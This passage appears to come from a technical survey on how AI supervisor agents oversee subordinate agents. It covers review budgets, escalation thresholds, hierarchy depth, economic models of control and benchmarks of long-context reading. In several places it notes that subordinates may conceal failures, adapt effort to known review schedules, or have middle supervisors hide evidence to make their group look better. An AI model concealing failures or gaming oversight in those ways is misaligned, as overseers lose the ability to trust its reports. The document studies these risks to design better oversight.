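A supervisor that wants more detail can ask for everything at once or ask a series of smaller questions. Planning researchers worked out this trade-off before language models. Their agents held plans as hierarchies, with broad tasks at the top and detailed steps below. A coordinator looked for a combination of plans that didn't conflict, and could request summaries one task at a time, two levels at a time or all at once. The delay was

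(n − 2)ℓ + s/b,

where n is the number of messages, ℓ the delay per message, s the total size and b the bandwidth. The formula subtracts two because three agents sent their first summaries simultaneously.

In a small manufacturing problem, requesting two levels at a time took 4 messages and 10,525 bytes, while requesting everything at once took 3 messages and 16,268 bytes. At a transmission speed of 100 bytes per second, asking about one task at a time was fastest if each message added a delay of less than 3 seconds, and requesting everything at once was fastest if the delay was above 58 seconds. Requesting two levels at a time was fastest in between.

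The difference can be much larger in big hierarchies. Suppose each task has three subtasks, the hierarchy is ten levels deep and the coordinator finds a solution at the fifth level. With summaries of one kilobyte per task, requesting two levels at a time takes 9 messages and 3,276 kilobytes, while requesting everything at once takes 3 messages and 246,033 kilobytes. At 100 kilobytes per second and a one-second delay per message, the first method takes about 40 seconds and the second about 41 minutes.

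Those savings depend on summaries getting shorter towards the top. They barely shrank in the manufacturing problem because the tasks used mostly different resources and each had to stay in the summary. A coding supervisor would have the same trouble with eight subordinates whose changes had nothing in common.

With language models, each message adds the delay of a model call, and the supervisor's attention limits how much it can usefully receive. A few medium-sized requests will therefore often work better than a full log or a long series of small questions. The lookup task in the previous section had the same trade-off.

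Requests from subordinate agents can also be batched. In *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025), small models pass difficult cases to a larger DeepSeek model, and a router groups the requests to reduce overhead. But a question that blocks all further work shouldn't wait for a batch to fill.

### Dividing a limited review budget

A supervisor with too little capacity to review everything also has to choose which kinds of work to oversee. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, proposes a formula for this. For each type of task, let σ be the share of attempts that succeed before anyone corrects them. Let α be the amount of that work the supervisor delegates under oversight, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula assumes that overseeing an amount α costs

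α² / √(σ(1 − σ)).

Doubling the amount therefore quadruples the cost, and oversight costs more when success is either very likely or very unlikely. Minimising the total cost while still delivering enough successful work gives

α* = min( α_max, (λ/2) · σ · √(σ(1 − σ)) ).

Here α_max is the most work that the supervisor's trust policy allows, and λ scales all the amounts up or down to meet the delivery target. Below that cap, the allocation is highest when σ = 0.75. A task type with a 50% success rate gets 77% of that peak amount, one with 95% gets 64%, and one with 99% gets 30%. Azevedo reasons that reviewing very weak work mostly leads to rework and that reviewing very strong work seldom finds an error.

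But α measures how much work is delegated, not how much of it is reviewed. Taken literally, the formula gives less work to a subordinate that succeeds 99% of the time than to one that succeeds 75% of the time. Most supervisors would rather give the reliable one more work and review it less. The formula's result comes from the assumed cost of oversight, which Azevedo argues for but doesn't measure. The formula also can't help divide work among eight subordinates with the same success rate, because it gives them all the same amount.

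A second formula is more useful here. If a review catches a share r of errors and the target success rate is p, the supervisor must review at least

(p − σ) / ((1 − σ)r)

of the work. To raise the success rate in the running example from 95% to 99% with perfect reviews, the supervisor would have to check 80% of the logs, at 16,000 tokens per subordinate. That assumes it doesn't know which work failed. If honest subordinates flag 80% of their failures, checking the flagged 4% of logs reaches the same target for 1,300 tokens, including the reports. Random audits still have a use, because flags don't help with failures that subordinates miss or conceal.

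Azevedo also estimates how long a system can run before someone needs to intervene:

time = (best achievable quality − minimum quality − loss from complexity) / rate of decline.

In a partly reconstructed software workflow with 2,400 items, the formula gave (0.86 − 0.75 − 0.046) / 0.012, or about 5.3 units of time. A supervisor could use this result to set the interval for regular reports, but should choose a shorter one because the formula gives an average and overestimated the time by about 20% in simulations.

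The same workflow shows why a supervisor should measure the success rate of a subordinate's uncorrected work. One stage succeeded 62% of the time before review and 90% afterwards. A supervisor that looked only at the 90% figure would trust that subordinate too much and ask for too few reports.

The tests were mostly simulations built on the same assumptions as the formulas: work is either right or wrong, the reviewer catches a fixed share of errors, and agents don't adapt to being reviewed. In one test, sending work to the right reviewer and prioritising uncertain items raised the success rate from 54.5% to 57.9%. Azevedo didn't compare the method with strong existing ones, such as those software testers use, so it's unclear whether a supervisor would gain anything by adopting it.

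### Subordinates that ask about everything

Exception reporting leaves the subordinate to decide when it needs help, and an uncertain subordinate might treat every choice as an exception. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simple threshold for this decision. If a question costs c_ℓ and a wrong action costs c_w, the subordinate should ask when its probability of being right is below

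1 − c_ℓ/c_w.

In the running example, if a question leads the supervisor to check the log, the subordinate should ask when it is less than 96% sure, a threshold that matches the 4% failure rate found earlier. If answering a question takes only 2,000 tokens, the threshold rises to 99.6%, and a subordinate that asks constantly may be doing the right thing. But most choices matter much less. If a wrong variable name takes 5,000 tokens to fix, for example, the subordinate should ask only when it is less than 60% sure.

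Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, adds that the stronger agent may also get the answer wrong. When a weaker model has nearly finished, it should hand the task over if its own chance of success is below

q − γ/L,

where q is the stronger model's chance of success, γ is the cost of handing over and L is the cost of an error. Earlier on, it may be better to continue for a while, since the next few steps may resolve the doubt. In a small test, a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model handed tasks to a 7-billion-parameter one. Handing over partway through an answer worked better than deciding afterwards at the same cost. The main risk is a model that is confidently wrong, because no threshold will make it ask.

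Some models ask too often. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, along with an estimate of how accurate a prediction would be, and let them act on their own prediction or pass the decision to a human. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would pass on half its decisions. This accuracy was above 91% for four of the eight, including GPT-5-nano and Llama 3.3 70B, but only about 54% for Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-mini. Neither size nor model family predicted the difference, so a supervisor would have to test each subordinate model.

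When a task leaves out information, agents seem to ask too few questions more often than too many. In HiL-Bench, models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks when they had all the information. When they had to ask for some of it, the best model solved fewer than 40%. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the planted problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59%, but only 36% of its questions were relevant.

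Newer models still have trouble choosing what to ask. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate computers for simulated users. On information tasks, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked questions in more than 5% of runs. Of the 609 questions from all models, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement. On *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, adding a separate step for questions helped agents find more missing information and complete more tasks, but it also led them to ask more unnecessary questions.

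Except in Shaikh's test, the questions in these experiments went to people or simulated people. An AI supervisor can answer faster and more cheaply than a person, so it can tolerate more unnecessary questions, though each one still takes up its attention.

Telling a subordinate what questions and errors cost can help it decide when to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models that a wrong action cost four times as much as asking. When GPT-5-mini was given this information and also reasoned more, its share of correct decisions about when to ask rose from 65% to 87%. Qwen3.5-9B improved from 62% to 79% with both changes, but hardly at all with either alone. Training it to calculate the expected costs brought it to almost 100%, even on a type of decision it hadn't trained on. But the trained model read its chance of being right from the prompt. When the prompt left this out, it made up a figure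 and its score fell to about 84%. A coding subordinate would normally have to estimate the figure itself.

A supervisor can also say directly which actions need approval. On PersonaCUABench's action tasks, agents asked a question in 16% of runs when the user told them to act and in 78% when the user wanted to review first. Most of the questions in the review-first runs just asked for confirmation.

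## How many subordinates and how many layers

Suppose the coding project grows and needs 64 subordinates instead of eight. One supervisor could direct all 64, or it could direct a few other supervisors that each direct a group. The supervisors in the middle would also be subordinates, so "workers" here means the 64 agents at the bottom.

*Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009), a survey of economic models, starts from the revelation principle. Under this theorem's assumptions, an organisation in which everyone reports to one central decision maker and follows its instructions does at least as well as any hierarchy, so it needs no middle layer. The theorem assumes that communicating and processing information use no resources, that the decision maker can commit in advance to how it will use reports, and that the others don't collude. For AI supervisors, the first assumption is the most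 obviously false, because reading 64 reports takes time and attention.

Economists have modelled several costs that could justify extra layers or limit their number. They disagree about how large a hierarchy can usefully grow, mainly because they count different costs.

### Losses between layers

Oliver Williamson gave the standard account in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). By "control" he meant the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. He argued that every layer reduces it, because instructions and information change as people pass them on. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) describes the psychology experiments he relied on, in which each person retold a story or redrew a picture from the previous person's version. After eighteen redrawings, an owl had become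 a recognisable cat. Participants could be quite satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

If each layer preserves a share a, then d supervisory layers preserve a^d. The number of supervisors follows from the span. Goubko and Mishin, in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, give it as (n − 1)/(r − 1) for n workers and a span of r at every level. With 64 workers and 95% preserved per layer, the options look like this:

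| Span | Supervisors | Layers | Share preserved | Reports the top supervisor reads | Reports in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21 | 3 | 86% | 4 | 84 |
| 8 | 9 | 2 | 90% | 8 | 72 |
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 95% | 64 | 64 |

The single supervisor preserves the most information but has to read 32,000 tokens, at 500 tokens per report. If each supervisor has four subordinates, none reads more than 2,000 tokens. The middle layers add at most 20 reports, or 10,000 tokens, which is a small concern compared with the information those layers might lose.

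Suppose 5% of the workers fail and honestly flag it, and each failure causes 500,000 tokens of rework if the top supervisor doesn't hear about it. On average 3.2 workers fail, so the expected rework from lost flags is 80,000 tokens with one layer, 156,000 with two and 228,000 with three. But many failures never need to reach the top. If a worker's immediate supervisor can get the fault repaired, it doesn't matter whether the layers above lose the flag.

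How often that works depends on how the work is divided. Two workers picked at random share an immediate supervisor 11% of the time with a span of 8, and 5% of the time with a span of 4. If parts of the program affect each other at random, most problems between them have to go to a higher supervisor. A supervisor can reduce the number that do by putting interdependent parts in one group, such as all the code that reads or writes dates.

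Williamson used his model to work out how large a firm should be. In a simplified version where every agent costs the same, profit is

P(as)^d − w(1 + s + s² + … + s^d).

Here s is the span, P is the value of a worker's output if nothing gets lost, and w is the cost of an agent. When s = 8, P = 2w, and each layer preserves 80% of the value, profit is highest with two layers and 64 workers, and adding a third layer would cause a loss. If each layer preserves 95%, profit is highest with ten layers and more than a billion workers. Losses between layers eventually limit size, but the limit may be far beyond any real project.

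The 95% figure may not be realistic. In the relay test by Ao and colleagues, accuracy more than halved over a chain of two agents. That test was unusually harsh, but it suggests that a supervisor shouldn't assume a high figure for prose summaries.

The table also assumes that a supervisor loses the same share whether it directs four agents or 64. Williamson's extended model drops this assumption and uses

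a(s) = exp(−ks²),

so that control falls faster and faster as the span widens. If k is such that a span of 8 still preserves 95% per layer, three layers with a span of 4 preserve 96% overall. Two layers with a span of 8 preserve 90%, as before, and a single supervisor of 64 preserves less than 4%. The ranking has reversed. Mookherjee cautions that Williamson's conclusions about larger firms seem to depend on this particular function, and nothing in the theory says that attention falls with the square of the span. The choice between wide and deep hierarchies therefore depends on which does more damage, reading too many reports or passing them on.

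In Williamson's model, control stays constant over time. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulate a superior whose questions depend on what it learned in the previous round, while noise slightly distorts every message. In eight of ten 100-round runs, control lasted for a while, then collapsed suddenly and permanently. They conclude that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. That sweeping conclusion depends on one assumption, that a poor request makes the answer disproportionately worse. In an earlier version without that assumption, they found fluctuations but no collapse.

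The feedback in their model is still a plausible risk for an AI supervisor. If all its questions come from earlier reports, it may never ask about a problem that no report has mentioned. Occasionally reading a log would give it another source of questions.

### Supervisors that also need supervising

Williamson took the loss at each layer as given. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, tried to explain it by how hard employees work. In their model, as Mookherjee presents it, employees prefer not to work, and supervisors divide their time equally among their subordinates. The more subordinates a supervisor has, the lower the chance that any one of them is observed. Employees caught idling lose pay for the idle time, but those who aren't observed get full pay, so effort falls as the span widens. Supervisors are tempted to idle too, so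 they need supervisors of their own. All supervisors in the model report honestly on what they see.

This looks like a recipe for a limit on size, but there isn't one. Suppose an owner directing n workers makes a profit of π₁, and that this exceeds P, the revenue from one person working full time. The firm can turn its lowest layer of workers into supervisors and hire M new workers under them. Profit then rises by

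(M/n)(π₁ − P),

which is positive and grows with M. The arrangement that kept the first workers busy also keeps supervisors busy, so the owner can repeat it at every layer.

One supervisor can keep several subordinates careful by checking on them at random, but only if the checks are unannounced. If employees know when someone is watching, they work only then. A firm with 64 workers would then need the equivalent of about 51 full-time watchers to keep them busy 80% of the time. Those watchers would need just as much watching, and so on up to the owner, who has only one person's time to give. An AI supervisor that opens logs on a fixed schedule could have the same problem if its subordinates know the schedule and adapt to it.

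Economists disagree about whether the argument is sound. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn write that a 1981 paper by Camacho and White refuted it mathematically, and that it survives only with "brave additional assumptions". Mookherjee accepts it and cites later models in which the result holds under other conditions, including one where the firm judges supervisors by their workers' output. Mookherjee's case is easier to assess because it includes the proof, but the proof needs strong assumptions, including that supervisors are honest.

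The economist Jean Tirole dropped that assumption in 1986. In his model, a supervisor can hide evidence about a worker but can't invent any, and the worker can pay the supervisor to keep quiet. The owner can prevent such deals by rewarding disclosure and by giving the worker less to gain from concealment, but preventing them reduces the owner's profit if the supervisor dislikes risk. In a hierarchy of agents, a middle supervisor's silence is therefore weaker evidence that nothing is wrong when concealment would make its own group look better.

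Qian (1994), in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, combined Williamson's approach with Calvo and Wellisz's. Each supervisor's effort now affects output directly, as well as through the people it watches. With M workers, revenue is

P · M · a₀ · a₁ · … · a_d,

where a₀ is the workers' effort and the other terms are the efforts of the supervisors above them, each between 0 and 1. A supervisor with a span of s checks each subordinate with probability 1/s. To make effort worthwhile, the firm has to pay the subordinate s times what that effort costs it. A wider span therefore saves on supervisors but raises pay.

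There are conflicting accounts of what Qian proved. According to Mookherjee, the size of the firm is limited when nobody can work at full effort, because the product of many numbers below 1 shrinks towards zero. Mookherjee adds that the model doesn't explain why a supervisor's effort should affect output twice. Goubko and Mishin read Qian as showing that profit keeps rising with size. Qian also found that effort increases towards the top, which could make this possible. If the lowest layer loses 5%, the next 2.5%, the next 1.25% and so on, the product stays above 90% however many layers there are.

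This also suggests that if only one supervisor can run on a stronger model, it should usually be the one at the top. With 64 workers and a span of 4, a top supervisor that loses nothing improves the result as much as 16 such supervisors in the lowest layer.

### How long it takes to combine reports

Extra supervisors can also save time by reading in parallel. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treats managers as processors of limited capacity and judges an organisation by how many processors it uses and how long it takes to turn information into a decision. If each of 64 reports gives the number of failing tests and the supervisor needs the total, one processor that adds one number to a running total per step takes 64 steps.

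Eight processors can each add up eight numbers in the first eight steps. That leaves eight subtotals. Four processors then each add another's subtotal to their own, two of those four do the same, and finally one does. These three extra steps bring the delay to 11. If P is a power of two and divides the N items evenly, the delay is

N/P + log₂ P.

Adding processors helps less and less. Sixteen processors take 8 steps, 32 take 7, and 64 also take 7. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1996) notes that the time needed to combine n items grows at least as fast as log n, no matter how many processors are available.

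In Radner's arrangement of eight processors, the one that finishes with the total also reads raw numbers at the start, unlike the top supervisor in an ordinary hierarchy. With a span of 8, an ordinary hierarchy of nine supervisors takes 16 steps, because the top one waits eight steps for the others and then spends eight steps on their subtotals. It would save time by reading some of the workers' reports while it waits.

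Radner's delay applies when partial results can stand in for the originals. It therefore suits counts, maximums and lists of failures, since a supervisor can add eight counts of failing tests and get the exact total. It suits questions about whether parts fit together less well, because eight accurate summaries may not reveal that one group writes dates in a format another group can't read.

Keren and Levhari (1979), in *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy*, looked for the spans that minimise the combined cost of wages and delay, and found that spans should generally widen towards the bottom. Wider spans at the bottom reduce the number of supervisors needed. With the 64 workers, if each bottom supervisor reads 16 reports and the top one reads four, the organisation needs five supervisors and 20 steps. Swapping the two spans still takes 20 steps but needs 17 supervisors.

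As wages matter less relative to time, the best spans in Keren and Levhari's model become more equal across levels. With a span of 8 at both levels, 64 workers need nine supervisors and 16 steps. With a span of 4 at three levels, they need 21 supervisors but only 12 steps.

Goubko and Mishin also find that every supervisor should have the same span, in a model that counts costs and effort instead of time. The firm in their model produces only as much as its least productive worker allows, much like a program that fails if any part fails. They also assume that managers accurately pass on what they observe about their subordinates. Unexpectedly, the best span is wider when problems are less standard. They explain that middle managers then tend to pass problems to the top anyway, so the firm needs fewer middle managers. This result follows from the cost function they chose, and they don't test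 it on real firms.

Their work comes from a Russian research tradition that began in 1969. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) compares that tradition with the mechanism design familiar to Western economists, and lists organisational structure among the subjects that only the Russian tradition covers. That may be why so many of the Western models fix the hierarchy's shape in advance or impose a regular one.

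The discussion so far has assumed that all the information arrives at once, but in a coding project it keeps changing. A supervisor reading a summary can't use that time to look at the current code. Van Zandt and Radner construct a case in which one manager should do everything alone, even though extra managers are free, because a subordinate's report is always worth less than a fresh observation. They compare this to reading today's newspaper instead of listening to a summary of the last five days' news. Likewise, a supervisor may learn more from running the tests now than from a report on tests run ten changes ago.

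Extra managers may still be necessary to keep up with the work. Economists including Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont (1994) have modelled organisations that process a steady flow of tasks. If 64 numbers arrive every 16 steps, four processors have just enough time to read them but none left to combine their subtotals, so the organisation needs at least five.

### Passing up only the hard problems

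Workers in these models report on everything, but in Luis Garicano's 2000 model of "knowledge hierarchies", they send their supervisors only the problems they can't solve. Workers know how to handle the common problems, and each layer above them handles rarer ones. A supervisor spends time on every question it gets, including those it has to pass on.

Let u be the share of problems that workers can't solve, and h the time a question takes a supervisor, as a fraction of the time a worker takes over one problem. One supervisor can then serve

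1/(hu)

workers. If h is 10% and the workers solve half their problems, its span is 20. If they solve 80%, it rises to 50. One supervisor can serve all 64 workers if they solve at least 84% of their problems.

When the workers solve only half, they generate 32 questions per round, more than three times as many as one supervisor has time to answer. Four supervisors in the middle can handle them. If they answer 80%, about six questions per round reach the top supervisor and take up 64% of its time. This is exception reporting with several layers, and it avoids much of Williamson's problem because the middle layer filters information instead of summarising all of it. But a worker that doesn't realise it is stuck won't pass anything up.

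### Changing the size of the team instead of its rewards

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, applies the economics of incentives to AI. A designer chooses the number of agents, n, and the share b of the team's measured output that each agent receives on top of a fixed payment. Measured output is the sum of all the agents' efforts plus a random error with variance σ²G(n), where G grows more than proportionally with n. An agent that puts in effort e bears a cost of ce²/2. The agents also dislike uncertain rewards, and r measures how much.

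If each unit of output is worth q, the best reward for a team of a given size is

b = q / (1 + rcσ²G(n)).

Noisier measurement calls for weaker rewards, because rewards then depend more on luck. But the designer can also change the size of the team. If G(n) = n^γ, with γ above 1, the best size and the best reward are

n = [1/((γ − 1)rcσ²)]^(1/γ) and b = q(γ − 1)/γ.

The second formula doesn't contain r, c or σ², so when any of them changes, the designer should adjust the size of the team and leave the reward unchanged.

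Suppose γ is 2 and rcσ² is 1/64. The best team then has eight agents, and each agent's reward share is half the value of a unit of output. If the variance of the measurement error quadruples, the best team shrinks to four agents and the share stays at one half. If the designer had to keep all eight agents, it would need to cut the share to one fifth.

Ray then adds a supervisory agent that can spend resources on more accurate measurement. Its reward also depends on the team's measured output, which gives it a reason to reduce the error. The workers' best reward stays the same, but the supervisor's is b√(n/2), which rises with team size. With γ = 2, quadrupling the variance cuts a supervised team from eight to two and halves the supervisor's best reward. The reward falls even though measurement is worse, because a smaller team needs less supervision.

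A supervisor also has to make a much larger team possible to be worth having. When γ = 2 and both teams are at their best size, the supervised team has to be more than twice as large as one that relies on a fixed, mechanical monitor. Ray also finds that the best supervisors should direct the best workers, so a designer who could put strong agents in both roles shouldn't use a strong supervisor to make up for weak workers.

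The rewards stay exactly constant only if G is a power of n. For other functions that Ray allows, the workers' best reward varies, but less than it would in a team of fixed size. The model also assumes that the agents are identical, and Ray expects the exact result to fail when they aren't. The paper contains proofs and numerical simulations but no experiments with real agents.

The largest gap between Ray's model and the coding team is that language models aren't normally paid for each subtask. Ray's agents are closer to systems that learn from rewards. The advice that a supervisor should direct fewer subordinates when their work is harder to measure seems more useful than the advice about pay.

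### Copies, fast readers and shared errors

Human supervisors are scarce, and in most of these models they earn more than workers. A developer can create an AI supervisor by running another copy of an AI model, so wide spans may save little more than the price of some tokens. In Keren and Levhari's model, this smaller saving would make equal spans more attractive.

Copying doesn't remove the overhead of coordination, though. Eight copies of an eight-worker team remain separate until something connects them, and Van Zandt and Radner point out that any headquarters brings back the overhead and delays that separate units avoid. Copying also weakens the case for a knowledge hierarchy. If a worker can't solve a problem, another copy of the same model may not solve it either, unless it has more information or more time to reason.

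The models of effort apply less directly to AI agents. An AI worker doesn't need rest, and withholding wages would have no effect on it. But it may have learned in training to stop as soon as the work looks finished, in which case the chance of being checked could affect its effort much as it affects a person's. Whether it does depends on how the particular AI model responds to checks, which none of these theories can predict.

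Reading speed matters more for the choice of span. In Radner's model, reading is what takes time. A language model can process a whole report in parallel but writes its own one token at a time, so writing is probably the slower part. Let t be the time to read one report and L the time to write a summary or decision. The total delay for 64 workers is then:

| Span | Delay | If t = 0.1 seconds and L = 10 seconds |
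|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12t + 3L | 31.2 seconds |
| 8 | 16t + 2L | 21.6 seconds |
| 64 | 64t + L | 16.4 seconds |

When writing takes no time, the span of 4 is fastest. The single supervisor is fastest if writing one summary takes longer than reading 48 reports. The timings in the last column are illustrative, but they show that fast reading can reverse Radner's ranking. The single supervisor's limit is then how accurately it uses 32,000 tokens of reports, which is a question for experiments.

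AI agents can also avoid some of the loss that Williamson described. Software can forward names and numbers unchanged, though these rarely survived many human retellings. The top supervisor can open the log of a worker three layers down and recover what the middle layers left out. In a deep hierarchy, middle supervisors could summarise most things but forward reports of failed tests and changes to shared interfaces word for word, with a pointer to the log.

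The Fermat team went further and put all 999 subordinates under one supervisor. If each supervisor had overseen at most 8 agents, the team would have needed about 143 supervisors in four layers. If each layer preserved 95% of the information it received, all four would preserve 81%. The team's shared database replaced much of this reporting.

Shared errors are a harder problem, because they make extra layers of review less useful. Among the 64 workers, 3.2 fail on average. If a supervisor catches 80% of failures, 0.64 remain after one layer of review. A second supervisor with the same catch rate but independent errors would reduce this to 0.13. If the second is a copy that misses exactly what the first missed, its review uses more tokens and still leaves 0.64.

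They also affect the best size of a team. In Ray's model without a supervisor, suppose the errors in measuring any two agents' work have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the total error is then proportional to (1 − ρ)n + ρn². Putting this in place of G(n) gives a best team size of

n = 1/√(ρrcσ²).

With rcσ² at 1/64, the best team size is eight if the errors are identical and 16 if their correlation is 0.25. If the errors are independent, the team can grow without limit, because each new agent adds more than it takes away. So a designer who uses many copies of one model should keep the team smaller, or measure its work by a method that doesn't share the copies' mistakes, such as running tests.

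Shared errors make spot checks more informative. If the 64 workers fail independently, there is a 96% chance that at least one has failed, but an agent that reads one log at random has only a 5% chance of finding a failure. If they all fail together, the agent will find the failure in any log it reads, unless it has the same blind spot.

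## How an AI supervisor is overloaded

A supervisor that directs 64 workers without a middle layer gets about 32,000 tokens of reports. Most current models can take in several times that much text, but they start making more mistakes long before their context windows are full.

### Accuracy and input length

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents on the same 15 tasks while increasing the material they had to search from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. The tasks involved tools such as email, spreadsheets and online shops. Each model made 75 attempts at each length, and an attempt succeeded only if the agent left the files and databases in the correct state.

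| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72% | 60% | 39% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64% | 40% | 21% | 17% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 75% | 39% | 8% | 3% |

These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. More material also meant more work, so the results don't isolate the effect of length on reading. But Zeng and colleagues rarely saw some of the mistakes in short runs. One agent stopped after finding that none of the first 100 products in a catalogue of more than 200 met the criteria. Another correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

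*General Decision Models* (2026) reports a similar decline in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among fixed answers. On one set of tests, Jev's accuracy was 93.5% with 4,000 to 8,000 tokens of input and 74.5% with about 20,000. All three models made the least use of evidence in the middle of the input, a pattern researchers had already found in older models. So even a supervisor that only has to choose between accepting work and checking it could miss a failure flag in the middle of a long set of reports. Software could reduce this risk by putting flagged reports first.

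The difficulty of the question also matters. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well on simple questions about 128,000 tokens of text, but every model did much worse as the questions got harder. *CL-bench* (2026) found that extra reasoning helped more models on long inputs than on short ones, but the most robust model, GPT-5.1, still solved only 16.2% of tasks with more than 32,000 tokens of context.

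Longer inputs can also lead a model to make up information. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and all were less accurate at the longer length. When asked about things that weren't in the documents, GLM 4.5 Air made up answers 3.4% of the time at the shorter length and 12.4% at the longer. A supervisor with the same weakness might credit a subordinate with running a test that no report mentions.

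### Early instructions and older reports

Long contexts only partly explain why models forget instructions. *FronTalk* (2026), a test in which models build web pages over many rounds of requests, found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled long contexts fairly well but still forgot earlier requests.

In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), agents with a standing instruction to report their status complied only 44% or 57% of the time, depending on the form of the report. Agents told to report in their final reply did so 99% of the time, even though the instruction was furthest back by then, so compliance doesn't simply fall with distance from the instruction. A supervisor that needs progress reports should therefore have software request them at each milestone instead of relying on one instruction at the start.

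When the context window fills up, software has to cut the oldest text, delete old tool results or replace the history with a summary. With 128,000 tokens of material, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 38.7% of *LOCA-bench* attempts without help, 40.0% when software deleted old tool results and 36.0% when it summarised the history. The success rate was 49.3% when the model could write programs that processed tool results and returned only what it needed. A supervisor could likewise run a program that counts the failed tests in eight logs.

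Removing old text can help a lot when that text has become misleading. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) tested an agent that filled in expense reports, where old copies of a form showed entries that had since changed. The agent fully completed 71.0% of the expense reports with its whole history, 79.0% with only its last five tool calls, and 91.6% with those calls and a short summary of what came before. The summary increased the number of tokens by only 3.4%. This suggests that a supervisor should keep the latest report on each part of the work and a brief record of the earlier ones.

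### What reports and summaries leave out

Shorter inputs are easier to use only if they contain what the supervisor needs. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model write 4,799 questions about what agents had done during 37 coding tasks. A reader model answered 52.0% correctly from the agents' reports, 73.6% from everything shown on the terminal, which was about four times as long as the reports, and 92.7% from the full log, which included the agents' reasoning. On a sample of questions that two models rated relevant to a supervisor's decisions, it answered 55.3% correctly from the reports and 91.4% from the log.

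The agents could usually supply the missing information. When Xu and colleagues asked the agents the questions, they answered 93.6% correctly. Often the report had mentioned the subject but given too little detail. For example, one report referred to a test with a fake database program but didn't identify the two test scripts or explain how their purposes differed. Adding another brief mention of a subject made no detectable difference, while adding evidence did.

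Better writing can recover some of this without adding length. When a model that had the full log rewrote the reports at about the same total length, the reader's accuracy rose from 67.2% to 75.5% on the cases tested. Telling the writer which kinds of information to focus on produced no detectable further gain. The test favours the logs because its questions came from them. A real supervisor also often won't know which question to ask.

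Summaries are especially likely to lose conditions. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) found that summaries tend to keep facts but weaken or drop the rules for using them. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes how shortening a message can turn an instruction to stop into a caution. For example, a subordinate could warn that a database table is unused but must stay until the backup finishes, and the top supervisor could be told only that the table is unused.

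In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), six models passed work along. Most of the loss came from summarising other summaries, and writing each summary from the original record removed that loss. A middle supervisor could likewise write its summaries from its workers' original reports, though it would have to read more.

Supervisors also create work for themselves when they fail to pass information down. In 29 of the 292 software builds in *AppSci-Bench* (2026), the supervisor had the name of a required data field but never gave it to the subordinate that needed it. The supervisor then has to deal with a failure that a better report from the subordinate would not have prevented.

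### Logs, summaries and structured notes

Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, compared several ways of telling one agent what another has done. The receiving agent had to continue unfinished work, which is a different job from supervising but requires similar information. On 739 artificial tasks, GPT-5.4 met every requirement at these rates:

| What the receiving agent read | Tasks with every requirement met |
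|---|---|
| Summary in prose | 42.8% |
| Most recent part of the history | 44.7% |
| Structured notes on facts, decisions, completed actions and remaining work | 52.1% |
| Full history | 57.9% |
| Correct current state, taken from the answer key | 85.3% |

The first three had the same token limit. All six models tested did better with structured notes than with the recent history, and the full history beat both. But when Li and colleagues also required the agent to record an order's status correctly, five of the six models did worse with structured notes than with the recent history, although most of those differences were within the margin of error.

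The last row of the table is unattainable in practice, because no subordinate has the answer key. But it shows how much work the full history leaves to the reader, which has to figure out what is still true and what remains to be done. A correct statement of both from a subordinate could be more useful to its supervisor than the entire log.

In *RobotUse* (2026), a main agent that received reports from subordinates succeeded in 54 of 120 robot tasks. A single agent that kept the full history succeeded in 49 and used 4.9 times as many tokens. The difference in successes could easily be due to chance. The history included repeated attempts and corrections that the main agent probably didn't need. *AOrchestra* found that selection also helped when a main agent passed context to subordinates, who did better with selected context than with all of it or only the task instruction.

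### Uncertainty over successive delegations

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, studied how sure a supervisor is about which subordinate to use next. They ran 679 tasks with seven subordinates and measured uncertainty by entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the supervisor chooses subordinate i. Entropy is zero if the choice is certain and about 2.8 bits if all seven are equally likely. They modelled its average value after t steps as

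H(t) = A e^(−γt) sin(ωt + φ) + β ln(t + 1) + H₀.

The first term represents swings in uncertainty as the supervisor tries different approaches, and these swings die away at rate γ. The second represents the effect of accumulating context, and a larger β means the supervisor is more sensitive to it. H₀ is a constant.

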